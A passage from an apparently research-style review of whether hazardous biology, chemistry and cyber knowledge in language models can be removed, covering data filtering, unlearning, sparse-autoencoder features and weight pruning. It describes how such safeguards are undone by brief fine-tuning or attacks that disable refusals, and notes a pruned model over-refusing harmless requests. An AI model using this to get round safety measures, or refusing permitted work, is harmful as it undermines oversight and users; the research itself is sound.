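To test the classifiers, Chen and colleagues had Claude write harmful documents by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, and the small model 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Chen and colleagues used the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the training data would have cost too much.

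They then added a second check by the prompted classifier, but the filtered model's harmful score rose slightly. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones the classifier had handled well.

They also tried adding a list of dangerous named entities and flagging documents that used those names especially often. This brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those documents. The result is relevant to whether a list of agents might be separable, but they didn't train a model using the list alone, and their filter removed whole documents, which contain much more than names.

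Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), which is the 33% reduction in the above-chance score mentioned in the biology section. At the same threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on natural science, general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose. Filtering too aggressively mainly lowered performance on natural science, as we would expect if the harmful documents also teach some ordinary chemistry or biology.

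The experiment doesn't show whether filtering reduced the model's chemistry knowledge, because the researchers didn't report chemistry separately. They gave one score for all the harmful questions and one for natural science, which combined chemistry with biology. Suppose the harmful test consisted of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and the model started with the same score on both. Biology would then make up about three quarters of the test, so a 44% loss in biology and no loss in chemistry would produce the 33% reduction. The researchers also didn't test how quickly the filtered model could relearn the material. O'Brien and colleagues did test this, but they had filtered only for biology.

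OpenAI has also filtered the training data of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for gpt-oss-120b and three other open-weight models, including Meta's Code World Model (CWM).

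| Model | WMDP chemistry | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 86.4% ± 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 86.3% ± 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 83.2% ± 2.0 |
| CWM | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 78.1% ± 2.3 |

Despite the filter, gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest score in chemistry and practically tied for the highest in biology. Ordinary science may be enough to answer many of the questions, or OpenAI may have removed material that is more dangerous than what WMDP tests. Without an unfiltered version of the same model, we can't tell how much the filter affected its scores.

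All four models scored at least 39 points above chance in chemistry, whereas Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance on its harmful questions. A filter that only slightly reduces a weak model's general chemistry knowledge might reduce a strong model's more, since the strong model has more of that knowledge.

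## Cybersecurity

A language model can help someone attack a computer system in two ways, which may depend on different weights. It can supply facts about named things, such as which program a published flaw affects, what a hacking tool does or which messages a network protocol allows. These facts are similar to the location of the Space Needle, and a developer might hope to remove them in the same way. The model can also supply skill, which is much closer to ordinary programming and consists of reading unfamiliar code, noticing an error in it and carrying out a multi-step plan even when some steps fail.

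### Why hacking skill overlaps with programming

Many security flaws are ordinary programming errors. Suppose a program reserves space for ten numbers, but a loop that should run ten times runs eleven. The eleventh number overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that space. A programmer trying to explain the resulting crash has to count how often the loop runs and compare that with the space available. A defender looking for flaws to patch and an attacker looking for one to use need the same reasoning to find the error.

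The weights that help a model predict a discussion of a crash also help it predict a security bulletin, so training does not push the model to learn reasoning about software errors twice. Turning an error into an attack takes some specialized knowledge, which could have its own weights, but much of the work is writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again, as in other programming. We should therefore expect most of the skill to be diffuse, though a smaller specialized part might be separable.

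WMDP's cybersecurity questions test both facts and skill. In their threat model, Li and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a program that uses the flaw), delivering the exploit, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. The questions about delivery and control mostly test facts, because they concern widely used hacking tools. Most of the questions are about finding flaws, and these also test skill. Li and colleagues emphasized that stage because it is often the hardest and can take years for a well-defended target.

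They also note that much less skilled attackers can use an exploit once someone has packaged it into a standard tool. Removing facts about such tools could therefore make a model less useful to a novice, even if the model could still program well. A capable attacker, or a model that works on its own, is probably limited more by skill than by missing facts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with the strongest closed models. The open-weight model still trailed, and this seemed to be less because it lacked basic security knowledge than because it was worse at keeping a long operation coherent, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into a working result.

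### Removing the facts

RMU can lower a model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions to about chance. The early version had this effect on Zephyr-7B, compared with three older methods:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | Share removed | MMLU | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | – | 58.5% | – |
| LLMU | 38.2% | 26% | 45.2% | 40% |
| SCRUB | 38.4% | 25% | 53.7% | 14% |
| SSD | 34.0% | 50% | 41.5% | 51% |
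| RMU (early version) | 24.9% | 101% | 57.0% | 4% |

On the larger Yi-34B, the same version cut the cybersecurity score from 45.8% to 29.2%, removing 80% of the above-chance score, while MMLU fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. As with biology, the older methods alone would have made cybersecurity knowledge seem inseparable from the model's other knowledge.

Unlearning again damaged knowledge of the nearest harmless subject. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr kept its accuracy in MMLU's college computer science, but its accuracy in computer security fell sharply. They had wanted to preserve general security knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. They built the forget set by searching GitHub for documents on the topics in the WMDP questions, and the Wikipedia retain set did not specifically protect introductory security knowledge.

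The college computer science result is limited evidence that a model's programming ability is intact. MMLU tests the subject with only about 100 multiple-choice questions on theory. A model could keep its score on these and still get worse at writing or debugging programs, which is where we would expect the damage if hacking and programming share weights.

A cybersecurity score at chance is also odd. If RMU had removed only facts about attacks and left programming intact, the edited model should still have answered some of the questions that depend on reading code. Zephyr may have been too poor at programming to do that even before the edit, when it scored only 18 points above chance. Or RMU may disrupt the processing of any text that resembles the forget set, including questions that need no special knowledge. The second explanation fits the gibberish that the edited Yi-34B produced when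 Li and colleagues attacked it with a cybersecurity prompt, as it had with their biology prompt.

A newer method gets a similar score without changing any weights. GUARD-IT, from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, cut the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, or by 92% of the above-chance score, while MMLU fell by less than one point. It works as follows:

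1. Before the model goes into use, the method sorts the forget texts into clusters by topic and records the model's average activity on each cluster at one layer.
2. When a user sends a prompt, a separate small network compares its meaning with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the model runs unchanged.
3. If one or more are similar, the method averages their recorded directions and takes out whatever the result shares with the retain texts. It subtracts a fraction of what remains from the model's vectors, then rescales each vector to its original length.

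For example, if the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the direction to suppress is (0, 5), subtracting a fifth of that direction leaves (3, 3). Rescaling the result to length 5 gives about (3.5, 3.5). This changes the vector much less than RMU, which pulled it toward (80, 60) in the earlier example.

GUARD-IT's small effect on MMLU shows that software can distinguish questions about cyberattacks from most other questions. It doesn't show that the model stores knowledge of cyberattacks separately, because the gate in step 2 uses only the user's text, not the model's internal activity. The method suppresses the knowledge without removing it, so it suits companies that keep their weights private. A request to debug a program may not resemble any of the clusters, even if the bug is a security flaw.

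### Why losing facts need not weaken an attack

A low WMDP score shows that a model can't pick the right answer from four options without help. A model that works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, can look up missing facts. It can open a tool's manual, and it can often read a program's source code to find out how the program handles network messages, much as O'Brien's filtered models could use an abstract in the prompt. A missing fact may therefore add only a few steps to an agent's work, but a manual will not help much if the agent can't follow the code.

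There is some evidence that models use different weights for recall and for reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) sorted directions in a model's weights by their estimated average curvature over a large amount of text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. A direction that the model uses only to recite one passage has high curvature on that passage and almost none on other text, so its average is low. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 100 on one text in a thousand and zero on the rest, its average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of only 1 on every text has an average ten times as high.

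Merullo and colleagues then deleted the low-curvature directions. The models largely stopped reciting memorized passages and got worse at recalling facts. They kept most of their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions about facts stated in the prompt. If cybersecurity is similar, an edit could remove many facts about tools and security flaws while leaving a model able to look them up and reason about them.

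The two groups of directions don't correspond exactly to facts and skills. Arithmetic, which most people would call a skill, declined along with factual recall. None of the tasks involved hacking, so which group exploit-building would fall into is a guess. The edit also affects facts regardless of subject, whether they are about network protocols or footballers, so it can't by itself remove a dangerous domain.

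An edit can change a model's factual knowledge without changing its skills, so a developer has to test the model on carrying out attacks to learn whether the edit made it a less capable attacker. Moonshot ran this kind of test in October 2026.

### Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeds Kimi K3, the model that Irregular examined. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stages after a model's initial training on general text. The main addition was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks covered hundreds of domains.

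Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the rise to security-related content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between initial training and reinforcement learning, and to some security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, it removed security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

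It also used the same recipe to train a version without these cuts. Most developers who filter their data never publish such a comparison, so this case is unusually informative. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes the test, an in-house benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. It uses real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and a mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to build an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment and retrieves a secret string. It gets up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length.

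Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

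The figure of a sixth depends on how we measure ability, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every attempt at every task. Solving 90.5% of tasks within three attempts then requires a 54% chance per attempt. The released model's score corresponds to a 43% chance, and Kimi K3's to 13%. On this scale, the cuts undid over a quarter of the gain. This calculation is rough because tasks differ in difficulty, but "a sixth" probably understates the effect somewhat.

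A bigger problem is that the test may have been very small. The third column of the table is inferred from the scores, all four of which match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If each score is the percentage of tasks solved, the number of tasks must be 21, a multiple of 21, or more than 220. With 21 tasks, the two versions' scores differed by two tasks. If the cuts had no effect and the six failures were divided at random between the two versions, a gap of at least two tasks would still appear about two thirds of the time. Even with 84 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference would include zero.

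If there were 21 tasks, the true effect of the cuts could be anything from nothing to about half of the gain. The rise from Kimi K3 to the released model is much more certain, since ten extra tasks out of 21 would be very unlikely by chance. An outside evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, also found considerable ability of this kind in Kimi K3. The model scored 32% on another test of building exploits, ahead of the model that had been the most capable open-weight one in June 2026.

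### Why so much ability remained

According to Antipov, Moonshot attributes hacking ability to general progress. As a model gets better at programming, finding errors and completing long sequences of actions, it also gets better at security tasks, even without further training on hacking. The strongest support is the gain of about 48 points that remained after the cuts. If the filter worked as intended, Kimi K3.1 Pro made that gain without training on any material about attacks.

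It is hard to judge whether the filter worked that well. Moonshot found the security content mixed into general data, and much of the relevant code isn't labeled as security-related. A programmer who corrects the loop in the earlier example may describe the change as fixing a crash and never mention security. A company that competes on coding also can't discard harmless code as freely as O'Brien's biology filter could discard harmless documents.

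A better filter would not fully solve this problem. Moonshot deliberately kept ordinary debugging tasks, which give a model practice at finding errors. If that practice transfers to security flaws, calling the filter incomplete means much the same as calling the skill diffuse. The two descriptions differ only for material about attacks that the filter missed. Moonshot could estimate how much it missed by having experts inspect a random sample of the documents and tasks it kept.

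Another possible cause is what Kimi K3 had already learned. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and the two cuts that Maier describes came after the initial training. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) says more broadly that the company removed cyber-related data from the "training corpus", but filtering later training data cannot remove what the starting model had learned. The new model may therefore have kept most of K3's security knowledge and become better at using it. A cybersecurity equivalent of O'Brien's experiment would also filter the initial training data, then apply the same reinforcement learning. If the resulting model still approached 81%, that would be much stronger evidence that hacking ability develops from ordinary programming.

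Training on agent tasks could also explain why the hacking score rose so much more than Moonshot's coding scores. On the company's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, about 5 points above K3's 55.95%, while the hacking score rose 48 points. The tests have different scales, but if coding ability alone drove the hacking score, we might expect the two gains to be closer.

The difference may arise because an exploit works only if every step does. If each step of a 30-step exploit succeeds 96.4% of the time, the whole exploit works 33% of the time. At 99.3% per step, it works 81% of the time, and at 99.7%, about 91%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore produce a large jump in the final score. Irregular had identified that kind of reliability as K3's main weakness, and practice on long tasks in any domain might improve it. Alternatively, some security training may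 have remained after the cuts and helped hacking more than it helped other coding. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

The test also gives the model the source code and a hint, which supply much of the information it might otherwise need from training. The score might therefore have fallen only slightly even if the cuts had removed every fact about the affected programs. An attacker who has to choose a target, find out what software it runs and discover a flaw without a hint would rely more on such facts, so filtering could have a larger effect there than it did on Moonshot's test. Giving both versions of the model the WMDP questions would help, since a large fall on those alongside a small fall in exploit-building would be direct evidence that facts and skill are separate.

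According to ChinaTechNews, Moonshot aimed to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", rather than to remove as much of that capability as it could. Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker at cyber tasks than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also wants organizations to be able to check their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. Attackers and defenders use the same skill, so even if a developer could remove hacking skill without damaging programming skill, defenders would lose something useful.

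The experiment therefore moderately supports the view that cyber skill is diffuse, but it provides little evidence about cyber facts. It also provides less evidence about separability than it could have. Moonshot reports that the filtered model remained strong at ordinary programming, and it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But without the unfiltered version's scores on the same coding tests, we can't tell how much, if at all, the filtering reduced coding ability.

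Nobody has shown how hard it would be to restore the lost ability. People who download the weights can train the model further on security tasks. Judging by the unfiltered version's score, they would probably gain less than ten points on Moonshot's test, and the model already solves four fifths of the tasks.

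## Features and weights tied to dangerous content

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing what models can still do after their weights are edited or their training data is filtered. Other researchers have looked inside models for parts that correspond to dangerous topics, and some of these parts are very small. In one model, a single direction responds to text about biological weapons. In another, setting fewer than 100,000 of 8 billion weights to zero prevents many harmful answers. These findings are the strongest evidence that dangerous knowledge is compact, but a small part that affects dangerous answers may not be where the model stores that knowledge.

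### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Because of superposition, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The standard version, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a large commercial model, works in two steps. First it gives each feature *i* a strength,

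*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

where *x* is the model's vector and training sets *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. Then it rebuilds the vector as *x̂*, a constant plus the sum of *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all features, where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Training lowers the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to each active feature's strength. The number *λ* sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

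The penalty also affects what counts as one feature. Suppose an SAE has learned the three arrows A, B and C from the triangle example, and the model's vector is (−1, 0). B and C at strength 1 rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 2*λ*. If the dictionary had room for a fourth arrow pointing at (−1, 0), that arrow alone would rebuild the vector with a penalty of *λ*. An SAE with spare room therefore tends to give a common combination of concepts its own feature, even if the model represents them separately. So the number of features a topic takes up depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

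### Features for biological weapons and insecure code

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. They found a feature for producing biological weapons in the largest SAE and one for insecure code in the smallest. The insecure code feature responded both to programs with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws.

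Features like these can influence what a model writes. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the insecure-code feature at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. Without the change, it wrote the same program correctly. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these features, since a model trained on varied text was bound to learn about such topics.

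Each feature is a single direction, but it is usually spread across many neurons. In a sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The number of directions for a topic also depends on how finely the dictionary divides it. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, lists similar cases for dangerous topics. For instance, it matches a feature for making weapons or drugs in the smallest dictionary with one in the largest that mostly concerns making drugs.

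Even the largest dictionary lacked features for many facts the model could recite. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a feature. Whether a concept had one depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The largest had only about 12 million, not counting features that never activated.

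This matters because much dangerous knowledge is rare. Suppose a laboratory finding appears 1,000 times in 550 billion tokens, the amount of text on which O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology models. That is once in 550 million tokens, so to find a feature for it we would need a dictionary more than 40 times as large as the one with 12 million working features. A model can still represent the finding by combining broader features. The feature for biological weapons is therefore evidence about how the model accesses the topic, but not about where it stores the findings that would help someone make a weapon.

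The arrangement of the features also suggests that dangerous and ordinary knowledge are somewhat entangled. Features with similar directions tended to have related meanings. For example, Templeton and colleagues found features for infectious diseases, immune proteins and vaccines near one for immunology. If a feature for a dangerous pathogen overlaps most with features for ordinary medicine, deleting its direction will do the most damage to the model's knowledge of medicine.

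### Turning biology features down

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested whether features could be used to remove dangerous biology knowledge. It used two versions of Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. To exclude lucky guesses, it kept only the WMDP biology questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older Gemma, this left 172 of 1,273.

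They began with one feature of the older model, which responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. Their example was a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero wherever it was active made no noticeable difference. When they set it to about −20, the model switched to a wrong answer, again with a probability above 0.99. Its accuracy on unrelated subjects did not fall.

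The failure at zero is the more informative result. Switching the feature off should have removed the answer if it depended on this direction alone, so other directions evidently carried enough information for the model to answer. Changing the feature from 10 to −20 does much more than delete it, because the change subtracts 30 times the feature's direction from the vector. That can push the model toward a wrong answer even if the right one is still available.

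Farrell and colleagues then changed many features at once in the newer Gemma, as follows:

1. They counted how often each of about 16,000 features was active on the WMDP biology papers and on Wikipedia text.
2. They discarded any feature active on more than 1% of the Wikipedia tokens.
3. They ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology papers and took the top 10, 20 or 50.
4. Whenever one of these features became active, they set it to a fixed negative value.

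Intervening on 10 to 20 features made the model unable to answer a significant share of the biology questions it could answer before. Using 10 features, about 0.06% of the dictionary, harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less than using 20 or 50. RMU reached similar biology scores with less harm to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but it harmed web text prediction more. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve a great deal to compete with methods that change the weights.

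The experiment didn't measure damage to harmless biology knowledge, where we would most expect it. The multiple-choice questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, chosen because they are unrelated to biology. A model that can no longer handle the concept of natural selection would presumably do badly in an ordinary biology course. The results therefore show that a few features can separate biology from history, but not that they can separate dangerous biology from the rest of biology.

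It is also unclear how much the content of the features mattered. Farrell and colleagues kept the same triggers but pushed the activity along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much worse in the newer Gemma, so the original directions must have had some specific effect. It worked just as well in the older one, which suggests that the features there served only to detect biology and that any large disturbance would then have spoiled the answer.

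### Larger dictionaries and lasting changes

Farrell and colleagues suggested that larger dictionaries with more specific features might help. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, using four small models that they had first taught facts about invented authors. For each author the models were meant to forget, they selected the 50 to 500 features that were most active on that author compared with the other authors. They reduced the most specific of these features to about 2% of their normal strength and weakened the less specific ones by a smaller amount.

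They measured selectivity by dividing the rise in loss on the author to be forgotten by the rise in loss on the other authors. A ratio of 1 means the edit harms both equally. They also measured feature overlap, which is the number of features active on both kinds of text divided by the number active on either.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K → 64K features | Shared features, 4K → 64K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 2.3 → 2.0 | 96% → 96% |
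| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 2.6 → 3.5 | 90% → 81% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.1 → 5.5 | 90% → 80% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 3.1 → 6.1 | 94% → 33% |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models considerably and the smallest not at all. Part of the improvement may come from smaller reconstruction errors rather than from how the knowledge is arranged. The method replaces the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction of it, so any error raises both losses and pulls the ratio toward 1. Larger dictionaries usually reduce this error.

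The models learned about the authors only through fine-tuning, so the authors were also as separate as any subject could be. Even in the best case, the loss on the other authors rose about a sixth as much as the loss on the author the model was meant to forget. Hatua and colleagues found no layer that worked best across models, and they did not test dangerous subjects.

Changing features while a model runs suppresses knowledge only while the SAE is attached, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it. *CRISP* (2025) changes the weights instead. It selects features that are more active on the target texts than on the retain texts, then trains the model to keep them inactive when it reads the target texts. This makes the suppression last, but a model can learn to keep a feature inactive without losing the facts behind it. A similar doubt applies to PISCES, because fine-tuning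 restored part of what it had erased.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

The most striking evidence of compactness comes from individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that models need in order to comply with harmful requests but hardly use for anything else. Their method is a form of pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero:

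1. They collected 412 harmful requests and had a version of the model with its safeguards removed answer them.
2. They calculated each weight's score, *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*, where *W* is the weight and *L* is the loss on the harmful answer. They averaged the scores over all the answers.
3. They listed the weights with the most negative scores, which are those that help most to produce the answers.
4. They scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and listed the highest-scoring weights as ones to protect.
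5. They set to zero the weights that were on the first list but not on the second.

The score estimates how setting a weight to zero would change the loss on the harmful answer. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit that the weight increases, the score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, and setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. Orgad and colleagues ignored the sign for ordinary text because they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence.

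They tried different lengths for the two lists and chose the combination that best reduced harmful answers without losing much accuracy on trivia questions. The final set contained 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

The final set is small partly because many weights matter for both harmful and ordinary answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first list contained the 0.004% of weights that mattered most for harmful answers, or about 320,000. If the reported range applies to that model, the second list must have excluded at least three quarters of them because they also mattered for ordinary answers. The overlap was smaller in the two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but their protected lists were also much shorter.

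Orgad and colleagues gave each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how willing the model was to comply and how specific and relevant its answer was. They used several attacks, the strongest of which disabled the model's refusals. Under this attack, pruning cut the score by 82% to 95% on requests from the dataset that supplied the pruning examples, while trivia accuracy fell by no more than five points. The results were weaker on a separate set of requests, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the Qwen models still scored 0.13 and 0.46 after pruning. Under five other kinds of attack, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%.

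The effect depended on which weights were removed. Zeroing an equal number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, and zeroing the next weights in the ranking reduced harmful answers less. General abilities survived reasonably well, with the largest loss in following instructions. But Llama refused many more harmless requests on topics close to harmful ones, including 70% of those for financial advice, up from 2%.

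Pruning weights chosen from one type of harmful answer also reduced the other types. For instance, pruning based only on answers about malware made the model much less able to produce hate speech or instructions for physical harm. The weights for different types of harm overlapped substantially, but their overlap with weights for trivia was close to zero. Malware and hate speech have almost no technical knowledge in common, so the weights they share are unlikely to supply knowledge about either.

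### The effect of alignment training

The separation is much weaker in models that have not had alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. When Orgad and colleagues allowed a loss of up to ten points in trivia accuracy, they could reduce the harmfulness score of the original Llama-3.1-8B by 57% and that of its aligned version by 95%. They also examined OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction for each version under the same ten-point limit.

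| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Refusal left intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 47% | – |
| After extension to longer texts | 78% | – |
| After imitating example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The last column shows that in the version trained only to imitate example answers, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more often, so it lost much of its effect once refusal was disabled. After the next training stage, pruning reduced the model's ability to write harmful answers even when the model could not refuse.

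Alignment may not be the whole cause, since later versions have also had more training of every kind. Pruning also worked about as well on the original Qwen models as on the aligned ones, which complicates the comparison. Orgad and colleagues point out that these original models already refused some requests, so their initial training data probably included examples of refusal. Size also mattered, as the smallest Qwen model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no separation.

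If alignment training is the cause, the pruned weights probably aren't where a model stores dangerous facts. A model learns most of its chemistry and programming during initial training. Refusal training strongly encourages it to treat harmful requests differently from ordinary ones, but creates little pressure to move that knowledge to new weights.

### How a compact route can lead to diffuse knowledge

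A small change to the two-weight model shows how both can be true. As before, one harmless skill uses *a* and another uses *b*, but the dangerous answer is now *g* · (*a* − *b*), where *g* is a third weight equal to 1. Setting *g* to zero stops the dangerous answer without harming either skill. The dangerous behavior is therefore compact and separable by the standard of Orgad's experiment. But the knowledge is still in *a* and *b*, and setting *g* back to 1 fully restores the answer.

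Fine-tuning is equivalent to restoring *g*. After Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, the models largely regained their ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples cannot teach a model the facts it needs to answer requests about many other subjects, so the models must have kept most of those facts. But the recovery was incomplete. Some answers had the form of a harmful reply but no usable content, and the pruned models scored lower than the originals in a second grading that considered only usefulness. Either pruning destroyed some knowledge, or 30 examples were too few to rebuild the whole route.

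The weights are also probably too few to contain a domain's knowledge, though they could influence how a model uses it. Models like these usually store each weight in 16 bits, so 80,000 weights take up 160 kilobytes. That is enough for roughly 27,000 words of plain text, if the weights stored nothing else. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 15,000 papers to identify risky biology.

Orgad and colleagues also found that the pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, although somewhat less well than before pruning. This is weaker evidence that technical knowledge survived, because explaining why malware is harmful requires much less technical knowledge than writing malware.

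Unlike *g*, which is a single switch, this route depends on a small number of weights scattered through much of the network. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning only the chosen weights in a few neighboring layers would have the full effect. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers out of 32 to 64 were enough. For harmful answers, no block covering a quarter of the layers was enough in any model, and in the two Qwen models even half the layers weren't enough.

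Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They replaced parts of a model's activity on a harmful request with its activity on a nearly identical harmless one, then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved toward those for the harmless request. The late layers had the largest effect, mostly through their MLP blocks. But the first token of a reply mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, while Orgad and colleagues graded whole answers. Late layers are also close to the output, so replacing their activity naturally brings the output closer to the harmless reply.

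Ganguli and Moraffah also replaced small groups of neurons one at a time, and no layer stood out significantly. They take this as a sign that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful answers. We would see the same result if the effect were spread thinly over many neurons, so the result isn't evidence that the set is sparse.

### The same method applied to facts

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a thorough enough pruning search could isolate any ability by applying the same method to factual knowledge. They scored the weights on the model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions, protected the weights that mattered for ordinary instructions, and pruned the rest in varying amounts. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. They found no setting that removed the facts and left harmful answering intact, and concluded that factual knowledge is not separable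 in the way harmful answering is.

This is weaker evidence that facts are diffuse than it seems, because writing a harmful answer requires facts. Specific and relevant answers get higher harmfulness scores, so a model that has lost much of its knowledge should score lower even if its facts and its tendency to comply depend on entirely different weights. A test of grammar, or of reasoning about facts given in the prompt, would have measured the damage more fairly.

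The trivia questions also covered general knowledge, while a developer would want to remove one subject and keep the others. It might be easier to separate the weights for virology from those for history than to separate the weights for all facts from everything else. The protected instructions probably drew on factual knowledge too, so protecting them would have kept many of the most important weights for recall out of the pruned set.

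Researchers could use the method to test a dangerous domain more directly by scoring the weights on answers to WMDP's biology questions, protecting the weights that matter for harmless biology, and measuring the damage to both kinds of knowledge. A developer would learn more from that result than from the trivia test, particularly if fine-tuning on unrelated virology failed to bring the answers back.

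## Training models to keep a domain in a removable part

Researchers who prune a finished model or search it for features are limited to the structure that ordinary training produced. A developer can instead choose a part of the model before training starts and train the model to store a domain there, as Ghosal and colleagues did for Wikipedia articles and the Harry Potter novels. Other researchers have done this for whole subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Those experiments show how separable a subject can become when a model is trained to separate it, and how much of the subject a model can predict without any training on it. They don't show where an ordinary model stores those subjects.

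### Gradient routing

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added a mask that blocks the gradients from chosen texts, or even single words, outside a chosen part of the network, so that only that part learns from them. The whole model is still used to predict the text.

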